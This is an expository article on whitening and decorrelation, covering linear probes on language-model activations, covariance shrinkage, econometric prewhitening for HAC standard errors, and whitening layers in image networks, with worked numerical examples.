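# How decorrelating internal activations changes what training learns and what probes find

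## What whitening does to data, learning and probes

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that makes a set of variables uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. The name comes from white noise, whose values are uncorrelated. Statisticians routinely use whitening to prepare data. Machine-learning researchers are also interested in it because variances and correlations in the training data influence which features a neural network learns first, and those in a trained network's internal state influence what a simple classifier learns from it.

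Researchers whiten the inputs of a network, the activations inside it, the updates that training makes to its weights, or the embeddings it produces (vectors that stand for images or texts). Econometricians apply a related operation, prewhitening, to time series, so that one value no longer predicts the next. The algebra is nearly the same in each case, but the correlations mean different things, so removing them can do harm in some settings and not in others.

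### Covariance, standardization and whitening

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers for a given input, called the activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, several thousand in a large language model. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes collecting a language model's activations over a large body of text and treating each coordinate as a random variable. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal, and the entry in row 3, column 309 measures how much the 3rd and 309th coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector.

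Data are isotropic when they have equal variance in all directions. Language-model activations are very far from isotropic. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Meta's Llama model whose activations have 8,192 coordinates, and found that the variance in their data was spread over fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Because they mostly rise and fall together, the data have a variance of 1.9 in the direction of their sum, (1, 1)/√2, but only 0.1 in the direction of their difference, (1, −1)/√2.

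Standardization, the usual first step with such data, subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Here that changes nothing, since the means are already 0 and the standard deviations 1, so the correlation and the 19-to-1 ratio between the two directions remain. Much current practice only standardizes. For example, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) standardizes each coordinate of a language model's activations, with no further preprocessing, and uses a classifier to detect errors from them. *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that batch normalization, a common network layer that rescales activations during training, also standardizes without removing correlations.

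Decorrelation needs a rotation. The coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 have no correlation, but their variances are still 1.9 and 0.1. Whitening also divides each of them by its standard deviation. In one formula,

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ^(−1/2) is the matrix with the same eigenvectors as Σ and with eigenvalues 1/√λ. In the example it shrinks the strong direction to 0.73 of its size and stretches the weak one by about 3.2. The stretch applies to everything that lies along the weak direction, noise included: a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1 comes out at 0.32. Compared with the strong direction, the weak one has grown by a factor of 4.4.

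### PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening

The formula above is one choice among infinitely many. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, start from the condition that a matrix W has to satisfy in order to whiten, WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. If W satisfies it, so does W followed by any rotation (or reflection), because white data stay white however one turns them. Three choices are common, and in the example they give these coordinates:

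| Method | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂ | 1.94x₂ − 1.22x₁ |
| PCA | 0.51(x₁ + x₂) | 2.24(x₁ − x₂) |
| Cholesky | x₁ | 2.29x₂ − 2.06x₁ |

ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening uses the formula with Σ^(−1/2). It rotates the data onto the eigenvectors, rescales them and rotates them back. Kessy and colleagues prove that it stays closer to the original data, in average squared distance, than any other whitening, so the first new coordinate still resembles x₁. PCA (principal component analysis) whitening leaves out the rotation back, so its coordinates lie along the eigenvectors, in order of variance. Cholesky whitening is named after a way of factoring a matrix into triangular parts. It goes through the features in order and keeps only the part of each that the earlier ones don't predict, so x₁ is unchanged.

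All three whitening methods give the same distances between points. Before whitening, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the mean. Afterwards, the first is 1.03 away and the second is 4.47 away, because the second combination is rare in these data. A method that depends only on distances and inner products, such as a regression with a penalty on the squared length of its weights, therefore makes identical predictions under all three. The choice of whitening method matters for procedures that treat coordinates one at a time and for interpreting a single coordinate.

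### How variance sets the speed of learning

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear model with squared error the whole path has an exact solution. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, give it for gradient flow, the limit of very small steps. If the weights start at zero, then after time t the model has learned, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the share

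1 − exp(−λt)

of the best-fitting weight. With λ = 1.9, the strong direction reaches 90% at t = 1.21. At that moment the weak direction, with λ = 0.1, stands at about 11%, and it needs 19 times as long to reach 90% itself. Whitening sets both eigenvalues to 1, and the two directions proceed together.

This affects which features a half-trained model uses. Suppose the quantity to predict is x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant, so the correct weights are (1, 0). When the strong direction is 90% learned, the actual weights are about (0.51, 0.39). The model has learned the sum of the two features but very little about their difference, so it relies on the irrelevant feature almost as heavily as on the relevant one. With whitened data, the weights at the 90% point are (0.9, 0) in the original coordinates. If x₂ accompanies x₁ in the training data but not where people use the model, it is a spurious feature,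 and the first model will make errors that the second avoids. Simplicity bias is the general name for this tendency of training to rely first, or most, on a few dominant features.

Whitening can also hurt. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two noisy readings of one quantity. Their sum then carries the signal, and their difference is only error. Without whitening, the model learns slowly along the difference, so training can stop before it fits the noise. Whitening removes this protection. A least-squares fit is most vulnerable along the difference, because the sampling error of a weight has a variance proportional to 1/λ, which is 19 times larger for the weak direction than for the strong one. Wadia and colleagues make this argument for linear models and also prove that whitening discards information a network could use to generalize. Whether whitening helps therefore depends on what the low-variance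 directions contain, which cannot be determined from the covariance matrix alone.

The older reason for interest in equal eigenvalues was speed. *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, a 1990 conference paper, observes that gradient descent can reach the optimum in a single step of size 1/λ when all eigenvalues are equal, and that correlated inputs make them unequal. In the example, a step of 1/1.9 reaches the optimum along the strong direction immediately but closes only a nineteenth of the gap along the weak one, so closing 90% of that gap takes 43 steps. The step can't be made much larger, because the strong direction diverges above 2/1.9.

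### Linear probes and how to score them

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fitted to a network's frozen activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. It scores an activation x as wᵀx, where w is the probe's direction. The usual measure of a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

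The three most common ways of finding w are logistic regression, the mean difference and the linear discriminant (LDA). Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The mean difference Δμ is the vector from the average activation of one class to that of the other; researchers also add it to activations to steer a model's behaviour. LDA multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ_W, which describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, giving w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that this choice maximizes the variance of the score between classes relative to its variance within them.

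Suppose the two correlated features from earlier have variance 1 and correlation 0.9 within each of two classes, and the class averages differ by 1 on x₁ and not at all on x₂. The mean-difference probe points along (1, 0), so it uses only x₁. The discriminant points along (1, −0.9). On its own, x₂ contains no information about the class, but it predicts most of the noise in x₁, which the discriminant subtracts. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses a textbook formula for the AUROC of Gaussian scores, Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the gap between the two average scores divided by the spread within a class. The mean-difference probe has s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76, while the discriminant has s = 2.29 and an AUROC of 0.95.

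That gain depends on the two features staying correlated in the data the probe is later used on. If they are uncorrelated there, the discriminant adds noise instead of subtracting it, and its AUROC falls to 0.70, while the mean difference stays at 0.76. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark (2023) apply the covariance adjustment when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, and use the plain mean difference otherwise.

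The discriminant is the mean difference of whitened data. Whitening with Σ_W turns Δμ into Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ, and a probe along that vector scores an original activation x as Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹x. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) gives the discriminant rule in this form. Whitening with the total covariance, which requires no labels, gives the same direction because the total covariance differs from Σ_W only by a term along Δμ.

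Logistic regression also usually finds a direction close to the discriminant, and the two coincide for Gaussian classes with a common covariance and unlimited data. On real activations, all three probes can have similar AUROCs. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the mean difference across four language models answering medical questions. But on one style of text, the mean difference was ahead by 0.07.

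### When whitening changes a probe's predictions

An unpenalized least-squares probe makes the same predictions before and after an invertible whitening, provided there are more examples than dimensions. Any weights on the original data have a counterpart on the whitened data that gives the same scores, so the best fit in one set of coordinates is also the best fit in the other. Any effect of whitening on fitted probes must therefore come from something besides the fit itself. Whitening does change the mean difference, even with unlimited data, because the mean difference is not a best fit in this sense.

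The most common source of a preference for high-variance directions is a penalty on squared weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this penalty in whitened coordinates as the sum of v²/λ over all directions, where v is the whitened weight along a direction and λ is the variance. The penalty is therefore larger for weights along low-variance directions. In the example, it is 10 per unit of v² on the weak direction and 0.53 on the strong one. Least squares with a penalty of strength c keeps a share λ/(λ + c) of each weight, so c = 0.1 keeps 95% of the weight on the strong direction and 50% on the weak one, whereas on whitened data it keeps 91% on both. Early stopping has much the same effect, as the learning curves above show.

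Removing the penalty does not always remove the preference. When a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite optimum, and gradient descent drifts toward the max-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest weight vector that puts every training example at least one unit on the correct side. Which vector is shortest depends on the coordinates, and Holstege and colleagues find the same sum of v²/λ in this rule. With fewer examples than dimensions, such separation is almost guaranteed, as are infinitely many perfect least-squares fits, from which training has to select one. Probes on large language models often have fewer examples than dimensions. Most of the truth categories that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues assembled have about 1,200 statements, while the activations have 8,192 coordinates.

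### Inverting a covariance estimated from few samples

Too few samples also make the whitening itself unreliable. Whitening divides by the square roots of eigenvalues, and the small ones are the hardest to estimate. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, describe how the largest eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix are systematically too large and the smallest too small. *A Well-Conditioned and Sparse Estimation of Covariance and Inverse Covariance Matrices* (2014) illustrates this bias with data that are already white, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. For such data with p features and n samples, both large, random matrix theory predicts sample eigenvalues between roughly (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². With 81 features for every 100 samples, the range is 0.01 to 3.6. Whitening with this estimate stretches some directions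 tenfold when they needed no stretching, and a probe can then use them to fit noise in the training set.

The error in the inverse of the sample covariance matrix grows sharply as the ratio of features to samples (p/n) approaches 1, according to *A shrinkage estimation for large dimensional precision matrices using random matrix theory* (2012). With more features than samples, some of the matrix's eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the inverse does not exist.

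The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler matrix before it is inverted. The simplest version adds a ridge term, a constant c on the diagonal, which raises every eigenvalue by c. With c = 0.1, the eigenvalues of the example become 2.0 and 0.2, and the stretch on the weak direction drops from 3.2 to 2.2. When the ridge term is applied to the discriminant, the direction (Σ_W + cI)⁻¹Δμ, with I the identity matrix, turns gradually from the linear discriminant to the mean difference as c grows. Sadeghi and Becker place the midpoint at the value of c that equals the average variance per dimension, where the estimate and an isotropic covariance have equal weight. In the example this is c = 1, which halves the correlation and moves the probe from (1, −0.9) to (1, −0.45).

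Whether a ridge term c is large or small depends on the scale of the activations. In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker compare, the average variance per dimension is about 0.01 for Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 for Google's Gemma, so a ridge term of 1 would far outweigh Llama's covariance and barely change Gemma's. A very small ridge term is also risky when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The probe then approaches the part of Δμ that lies in directions where training examples of the same class did not differ at all, and with so few examples that lack of variation may be due to chance.

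A single constant also has the drawback of treating all eigenvalues alike. Nonlinear shrinkage, which Ledoit and Wolf developed and Holstege and colleagues use for their probes, corrects each eigenvalue separately according to where it lies in the spectrum. Both methods keep the eigenvectors of the sample covariance, so if a small sample gives inaccurate directions, shrinkage limits how far whitening stretches the data along them but does not correct them.

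## Prewhitening time series in econometrics

Econometricians work with series such as prices, output and unemployment, in which each value tends to resemble the one before. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Its simplest model is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1),

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where the shocks eₜ are white noise. Values k steps apart have a correlation of φᵏ, so with φ = 0.9 neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, and values ten steps apart still have one of 0.35. Prewhitening subtracts the predictable part: xₜ − 0.9xₜ₋₁ leaves only the shock. In practice the analyst doesn't know φ and has to estimate it from the same data.

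Economists prewhiten time series to avoid finding relations between unrelated series and to help calculate standard errors. Calculating standard errors is harder because it requires undoing the filter at the end, which magnifies any error in the estimate of φ.

### Testing whether two series are related

Suppose two independent AR(1) series both have φ = 0.9 and 100 observations. If successive values were independent, the correlation between the two series would have a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.10, and a 5% test would report a relation whenever the correlation was above 0.196 or below −0.196. For autocorrelated series, Box and Newbold (1971), in *Some Comments on a Paper of Coen, Gomme and Kendall*, give a variance that is larger by the factor

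(1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²).

Here the factor is 9.5, so the standard error is 0.31, and the 100 observations measure a correlation about as precisely as ten or eleven independent ones would. The test's threshold is only 0.64 standard errors from zero, so the test finds a relation about 53% of the time. Each series makes a few long swings above and below its mean, and a few swings can easily coincide by chance.

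Box and Newbold were explaining a mistake in a 1969 paper by Coen, Gomme and Kendall, which reported that British car production six quarters earlier and a commodity price index seven quarters earlier predicted the Financial Times share index. Coen, Gomme and Kendall obtained t-statistics of 14.1 and −9.9 from 51 quarterly observations, assuming that the regression's errors were independent from one quarter to the next. When Box and Newbold allowed the errors to be autocorrelated, the estimated effect of car production fell by two thirds, to 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the effect of commodity prices fell to about one standard error from zero. Using the current share index as the forecast gave a smaller average squared error than the original model at five of six horizons (386 against 969 for one quarter ahead).

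They also made five independent random walks (series with φ = 1) from a table of random numbers, removed the trends, and regressed one on another at whichever lag gave the strongest correlation. All ten pairs were "significant" at the 5% level. The search over lags explains part of this, but a similar search had produced the share index model.

The usual fix is Box–Jenkins prewhitening. The SAS statistics package's manual page, *ARIMA Procedure*, describes the steps. The analyst fits a time-series model to the input series x so that the residuals are white noise, uses that model to filter both x and the response series y, and correlates the two filtered series. Applying the same filter to both series preserves any relation between them. For example, if yₜ is 2xₜ₋₃ plus noise, then filtered y is twice filtered x from three steps earlier, plus filtered noise.

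The filter only needs to whiten x, and y can stay autocorrelated. The lecture notes *Vector Time Series and Spurious Correlation* give the factor as (1 + φ_Xφ_Y)/(1 − φ_Xφ_Y) when the two series have different coefficients. Whitening x makes φ_X = 0, so the factor is 1 for any φ_Y and the standard error returns to 0.10. Hitchcock's *Forecasting and Time Series* gives an example with monthly American milk and electricity production from 1994 to 2005. The raw series are significantly correlated at many lags, but they are nearly uncorrelated after differencing to remove trends and seasonality, and then prewhitening.

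An imperfect estimate of φ does little harm here. If the analyst filters both series in the example with 0.863 instead of 0.9, the variance of their correlation is only about 2% higher than with perfectly white series.

### Estimating a long-run variance

The same error in φ matters far more for standard errors. Suppose we estimate the mean of one such series from 100 observations, with φ = 0.9 and shocks of variance 1. Each observation has variance 1/(1 − φ²) = 5.26, so the textbook formula gives the mean a standard error of √(5.26/100) = 0.23. The true standard error is about 1, more than four times as large, because neighbouring observations are strongly correlated.

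The formula should use the long-run variance instead of the ordinary variance. Stock (2015), in *Heteroskedasticity- and Autocorrelation-Robust Inference*, defines the long-run variance as the sum of the series' autocovariances at all lags, positive, negative and zero. For an AR(1) with unit-variance shocks, it is 1/(1 − φ)², which is 100 in the example. The standard error of a regression coefficient uses the long-run variance of the product of the regressor and the error.

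Stock explains that filtering the regression itself to make its errors white is valid only if past errors are unrelated to the present value of the regressor. This condition fails in his four economic examples. Economists therefore usually keep the original regression and correct only its standard errors.

Estimating an infinite sum from 100 observations is difficult. The most common method, by Newey and West, adds the sample autocovariances up to a chosen lag, with weights that decline to zero. In the example, where the true sum is 100, this method would give only 22 with four lags and 41 with ten, even with exact autocovariances. More lags reduce this shortfall but add noise. Stock ran simulations with φ = 0.9 and 100 observations, using another weighting scheme and two ways of choosing its width. Tests of a mean at the nominal 5% level rejected a true hypothesis about 21% of the time.

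The spectrum of a series shows how much of its variance comes from slow fluctuations and how much from fast ones. The long-run variance is 2π times the height of the spectrum at frequency zero. A strongly autocorrelated series has a sharp peak there, and methods like Newey and West's underestimate its height because they in effect average over neighbouring frequencies. Press and Tukey proposed prewhitening in a 1956 paper on airplane dynamics to flatten this part of the spectrum before estimating it, according to den Haan and Levin's *Robust Covariance Matrix Estimation with Data-Dependent VAR Prewhitening Order* (2000).

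Andrews and Monahan built the idea into a class of standard-error estimators for econometrics in 1992. Li and Hurvich (2025), in *Automatic Order, Bandwidth Selection and Flaws of Eigen Adjustment in HAC Estimation*, set out the procedure (HAC, "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent", is the name for standard errors that allow for unequal variances and autocorrelation):

1. Fit an autoregression, usually of order one, and keep the residuals.
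2. Estimate the long-run variance of the residuals with a weighted sum of their autocovariances. Their spectrum is flatter, so averaging over frequencies does less damage.
3. Undo the filter, or "recolour", by dividing the result by (1 − φ̂)², where φ̂ is the estimated coefficient. With several series, the coefficient is a matrix Â, and recolouring multiplies by the inverse of I − Â on one side and by its transpose on the other.

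With the correct φ, the residuals in the example are the shocks, whose long-run variance is 1. Recolouring then gives 1/0.1² = 100. The procedure is now standard enough that *Long-run Covariance Estimation*, part of the manual for the econometrics package EViews, lists it as one of three main approaches.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

In small samples φ̂ is too low on average. Sul, Phillips and Choi (2005), in *Prewhitening Bias in HAC Estimation*, give the bias as approximately −(1 + 3φ)/T for T observations. Part of the bias comes from subtracting the sample mean, which includes later values of the series and so correlates each lagged value with the regression's error. In the example the bias is −0.037, which lowers the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.863, an error of 4%. The recoloured variance then falls from 100 to 1/0.137² = 53, an error of 47%. The error is much smaller when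 φ is further from 1. With φ = 0.5, the same calculation gives a long-run variance of 3.6 instead of 4.

The figure of 53 is the variance at the average coefficient, not the average of the estimated variances. Estimates of φ in this example have a standard error of about 0.044. One standard error above 0.863 the recoloured variance is 115, and one below it is 31, so the occasional high estimate raises the average a good deal. Sul and colleagues derive an approximation that puts the average at about 81. (Strictly, the average doesn't exist, since φ̂ can land arbitrarily close to 1.)

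For the autoregression, their remedy uses recursive demeaning, which subtracts only the mean of the earlier observations. They also combine it with the Cauchy estimator, which uses the sign of the previous value instead of its size and is roughly as likely to come out too high as too low. To test these changes, they simulated regressions in which the product of regressor and error had an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9. The table gives the share of nominal 5% tests that rejected a true hypothesis.

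| Method | 100 observations | 300 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Newey–West | 34.6% | 25.2% |
| Prewhitened, ordinary least squares | 23.0% | 14.8% |
| Prewhitened, recursive demeaning | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| Prewhitened, recursive demeaning and Cauchy | 11.9% | 8.4% |

Prewhitening helps even though φ̂ is biased, and correcting the bias helps about as much again. With 100 observations, though, tests using the best version still reject more than twice as often as they should. The correction doesn't extend to regressions with a linear trend, where the bias in φ̂ is worse.

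### The 0.97 rule

An estimate of φ just below 1 makes the recoloured variance very large, and at exactly 1 the filter has no inverse. Andrews therefore replaced any estimate above 0.97 with 0.97, which limits the multiplier to 1/0.03², or about 1,100. Sul and colleagues object that researchers use this value, which came from simulations, regardless of sample size.

The 0.97 rule does the most harm in the KPSS test, which checks whether a series is stationary (here, whether it keeps returning to a fixed level) or contains a random walk. The test statistic has the estimated long-run variance in its denominator. When the series contains a random walk, φ̂ comes close to 1, recolouring inflates the denominator, and the statistic stays small. Sul and colleagues simulated series of 100 observations in which the random walk's shocks had ten times the variance of the added noise. With the rule, a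 5% test detected the random walk in only 5% of the samples, which is no more often than it is designed to reject a stationary series.

They propose a cap of 1 − 1/√T instead, which limits the multiplier to T. The cap is 0.90 for 100 observations and 0.955 for 500. With 100 observations, the detection rate rose to 56.5%, close to the 59.4% of the Newey–West version.

They say this gain in power comes without a loss of accuracy, but their own simulations include an exception. For a stationary series with φ = 0.95 and 100 observations, false rejections at the 5% level rose from 0.2% under the old cap to 12.4% under the new one, which is still better than Newey–West's 25.5%. The true multiplier in this case is 1/(1 − 0.95)² = 400, but the new cap allows only 100.

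### Choosing the order of the filter

A first-order filter removes only the dependence that an AR(1) can describe. den Haan and Levin simulated series of 128 observations in which each value depended on between one and four earlier values, and checked how often a nominal 90% confidence interval contained the true mean. When the true order was four, a first-order filter gave 69.8% coverage and a fourth-order filter gave 85.1%. Using too many lags when the true order was one reduced coverage much less, from 88.1% to 86.4%.

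They recommend using the data to choose the order. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) both weigh a model's fit against its number of lags, and BIC penalizes extra lags more heavily. With a true order of four, AIC gave 80.7% coverage and BIC gave 72.2%, because BIC selected about one lag on average. BIC finds the true order in very large samples, but at this sample size its heavier penalty excluded lags that mattered.

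In these simulations, step 2 of Andrews and Monahan's procedure did not correct for the autocorrelation left by a short filter. When the true order was two and the filter's order was one, applying the weighted sum to the residuals lowered coverage from 78.1% to 76.0%. The leftover autocorrelation was negative at the first lag and positive at longer ones, and the weighted sum counted mainly the negative part.

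Confidence intervals can also be far too wide. If 70% of each shock reverses in the next period, the spectrum has a dip at zero, where an autocorrelated series usually has a peak. In that case, nominal 90% intervals computed with a first-order filter covered the mean in essentially every sample. Choosing the filter's order by AIC reduced coverage to 95.6%.

### Doing without the cap

Li and Hurvich identified a further flaw in the 0.97 rule when it is applied to several series. Recolouring breaks down when an eigenvalue of Â is close to 1. Andrews and Monahan's rule instead caps the singular values of Â, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is never below the largest eigenvalue, so the cap prevents the breakdown, but it can also apply when no eigenvalue is close to 1.

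This happens when a regressor has a nonzero mean, as most economic series do. Earlier simulations had used regressors with means at or near zero. In one of Li and Hurvich's examples with a nonzero mean, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.25, safely below 1, but the largest singular value is 1.14. In simulations of that example with 500 observations, the rule altered the matrix 63% of the time. When the largest eigenvalue was 0.9, the rule altered the matrix 96.5% of the time and changed its entries by 61% on average.

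Dropping the cap does not solve the problem. Li and Hurvich simulated 1,000 samples of 200 observations with φ = 0.95, and in one of them the largest estimated eigenvalue was 1.0003. Without the cap, the variance of the estimates was 42 billion, mainly because of that sample. With the cap, it was 4.5 million because of many moderate outliers. They then replaced least squares in step 1 with the Burg method, which always yields a stationary autoregression, and the variance fell to 218.

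Their full procedure adds cross-validation. It leaves out one frequency at a time, estimates the spectrum there from the remaining data, and selects the filter order and number of autocovariances that best predict the spectrum at the omitted frequencies. The comparison uses only the lower frequencies because the aim is to estimate the spectrum at frequency zero.

The new method makes intervals much narrower than the capped ones but doesn't make them reliable. In a regression with 100 observations, φ = 0.9 and regressors with a nonzero mean, nominal 95% intervals from capped prewhitening covered the true coefficient 90% of the time and averaged 3.03 in width. An interval with the correct variance would be about 1.14 wide. The new method's intervals were 0.92 wide and covered the coefficient 80% of the time, compared with 71% for a weighted sum with no prewhitening. When Li and Hurvich gave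 the series third-order dependence, more than the two lags their search allowed, the new method lost its advantage over the weighted sum, and both covered about 70% with 200 observations.

The choice of method can determine whether a published coefficient is significant. Li and Hurvich regressed the American unemployment rate on the logarithm of GDP per person over 202 quarters and obtained a coefficient of −3.11. Its standard error was 1.97 with the cap, 1.21 without it and 1.41 with their method, so the coefficient was insignificant only with the cap. The eigenvalues were 0.88 and 0.79, and the largest singular value was 44. The effect of the cap also depends on units. In a regression of exchange rates on inflation, writing both as fractions instead of percentages raised the standard error with the cap by 82%.

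### What carries over to activations

Whitening activations has the same main weakness as recolouring, because both invert something estimated from data and so magnify small errors. In the example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the linear discriminant divides by the variance along their difference, which was 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. An estimate of 0.863 for the correlation would make it divide by 0.137 and give that direction 27% too little weight. Recolouring divides by the square of 1 − φ̂, so the same error in φ̂ would make its result 47% too small. Capping φ̂ serves much the same purpose as shrinking a covariance matrix, and the right strength is just as hard to find. However, whitening with a sample covariance matrix typically stretches the weakest directions too much, whereas recolouring typically multiplies by too little.

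In a table whose rows are observations and whose columns are features, prewhitening removes correlation between successive rows, while whitening activations removes correlation between columns. Shuffling the rows would destroy the autocorrelation but leave the covariance matrix of the features unchanged. A filter that makes each series white may therefore leave the features correlated, and whitening the features may leave dependence over time.

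Dependence over time can still distort estimates of the correlation between features. *On the Impact of Serial Dependence on Penalized Regression Methods* shows that unrelated autoregressive series can have high sample correlations, which make penalized regressions on them less accurate, and proposes prewhitening the series first. With 100 successive observations of independent features that all have φ = 0.9, typical off-diagonal entries of the sample correlation matrix would be about 0.3 in magnitude, so whitening with that matrix would mix unrelated features.

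## Whitening layers inside a network

A whitening layer whitens the activations that pass through it while the network trains. It has to re-estimate their covariance matrix at every step because the activations change whenever the weights do, and it usually has only the few hundred examples in the current mini-batch to work from. Lei Huang and colleagues did much of the work on these layers between 2018 and 2020, using image classifiers that are small by current standards. They started from batch normalization, a widely used layer that Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015.

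### The missing step in batch normalization

Batch normalization treats each coordinate of the activations separately:

x̂ = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the coordinate's mean and variance over the mini-batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. The formula standardizes each coordinate separately and then rescales and shifts it, so it does not remove correlations between coordinates.

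Ioffe and Szegedy knew that whitening a network's inputs speeds up training, but decided against whitening its inner layers because it was expensive and hard to differentiate. They did not test it, according to Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, who did. During training, their layer works in five steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the mini-batch, with a small constant added to the diagonal of Σ.
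2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ, and use them to form Σ^(−1/2).
3. Subtract μ from each activation and multiply the result by Σ^(−1/2).
4. Apply a learned scale and shift, as in batch normalization.
5. Update running averages of μ and Σ^(−1/2).

The network uses the running averages after training, when it may have to classify one image at a time and has no batch to compute a covariance from.

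The difficult part is backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss changes with each weight. A change in one example's activation alters μ and Σ, and therefore the output for every other example in the batch. Natural Neural Networks, a 2015 method, treats the whitening matrix as a fixed parameter and recomputes it periodically. This leaves the effect out of the gradient, which can make training unstable. Huang and colleagues instead differentiate through the eigendecomposition. The derivative contains the factor 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) for each pair of eigenvalues, so it becomes very large when two are nearly equal.

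### Why PCA whitening fails and ZCA whitening works

PCA and ZCA whitening give the same distances between points, but only ZCA works well in whitening layers. The next layer applies the same weights to the first coordinate in every batch, so that coordinate has to keep roughly the same meaning. But PCA whitening orders its coordinates by variance, and the order can change from batch to batch.

Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.05 in one batch and −0.05 in the next. In the first batch their sum has the larger variance, so PCA whitening makes it the first coordinate and turns the point (1, 1) into (1.38, 0). In the second batch their difference comes first, and the same point becomes (0, 1.45). ZCA whitening rotates the data back to the original axes, so the result changes little, from (0.98, 0.98) in the first batch to (1.03, 1.03) in the second.

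Huang and colleagues call this problem stochastic axis swapping. They trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, using the whole training set at every step. Even so, a four-layer network with PCA whitening did about as well as random guessing, because the changing weights were enough to reorder the axes. With ZCA whitening, the network learned faster than one without whitening.

### Whitening in groups

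A mini-batch is often too small to estimate a full covariance matrix well. With 128 features and 256 independent examples, the random matrix formula given earlier puts the sample eigenvalues of white data between 0.09 and 2.9. Whitening would then stretch some directions by a factor of up to 3.4, even though the data is already white. With 16 features, the range is 0.56 to 1.56 and the largest stretch is 1.33.

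Group whitening therefore divides the features into groups and whitens each group separately, leaving correlations between groups in place. With one feature per group, it is the same as batch normalization. A six-layer face-recognition network with 128 features per layer and batches of 256 trained noticeably more slowly with groups of one feature or a single group of 128 than with intermediate sizes such as 16. Smaller groups also require less computation. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position of an image, so each position counts as a separate example and the estimates use more data.

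On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, whitening in groups of 16 lowered the test error by 0.38 to 1.44 percentage points compared with batch normalization, depending on the set-up. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. There the researchers used residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They put only one whitening layer in each network, before the first block, because their implementation was slow. The error fell by 0.07 to 0.58 points across four network depths, including a drop from 24.87% to 24.29% for a 50-layer network.

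### Replacing the eigendecomposition

Graphics processors are inefficient at eigendecompositions but very good at multiplying matrices. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, therefore approximate the ZCA matrix by repeated multiplication. They divide Σ by its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) to get Σ_N, start with P₀ = I, and repeat

Pₖ = ½(3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³Σ_N).

The matrices Pₖ approach Σ_N^(−1/2), which gives Σ^(−1/2) when divided by the square root of the trace of Σ. Dividing Σ by its trace before iterating keeps the eigenvalues small enough for the iteration to converge.

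Strong directions converge first. In the example with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, one iteration brings the variance along the strong direction to 0.998. The variance along the weak direction reaches 0.11 after one iteration, 0.44 after three and 0.93 after five. In a large layer, a direction with 0.05% of the total variance would reach only about 0.03 after five iterations. Stopping early has an effect similar to shrinkage because it limits how far the layer stretches the directions with the least reliable estimates.

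On CIFAR-10, training was slower with zero or seven iterations than with the settings in between, and seven also gave a clearly higher test error. With the usual five iterations, the layer lowered the test error by 0.53 to 1.11 points compared with batch normalization. A forward and backward pass with 128 features took 13.9 milliseconds, about as long as an ordinary convolution, compared with 35.0 milliseconds for the original version.

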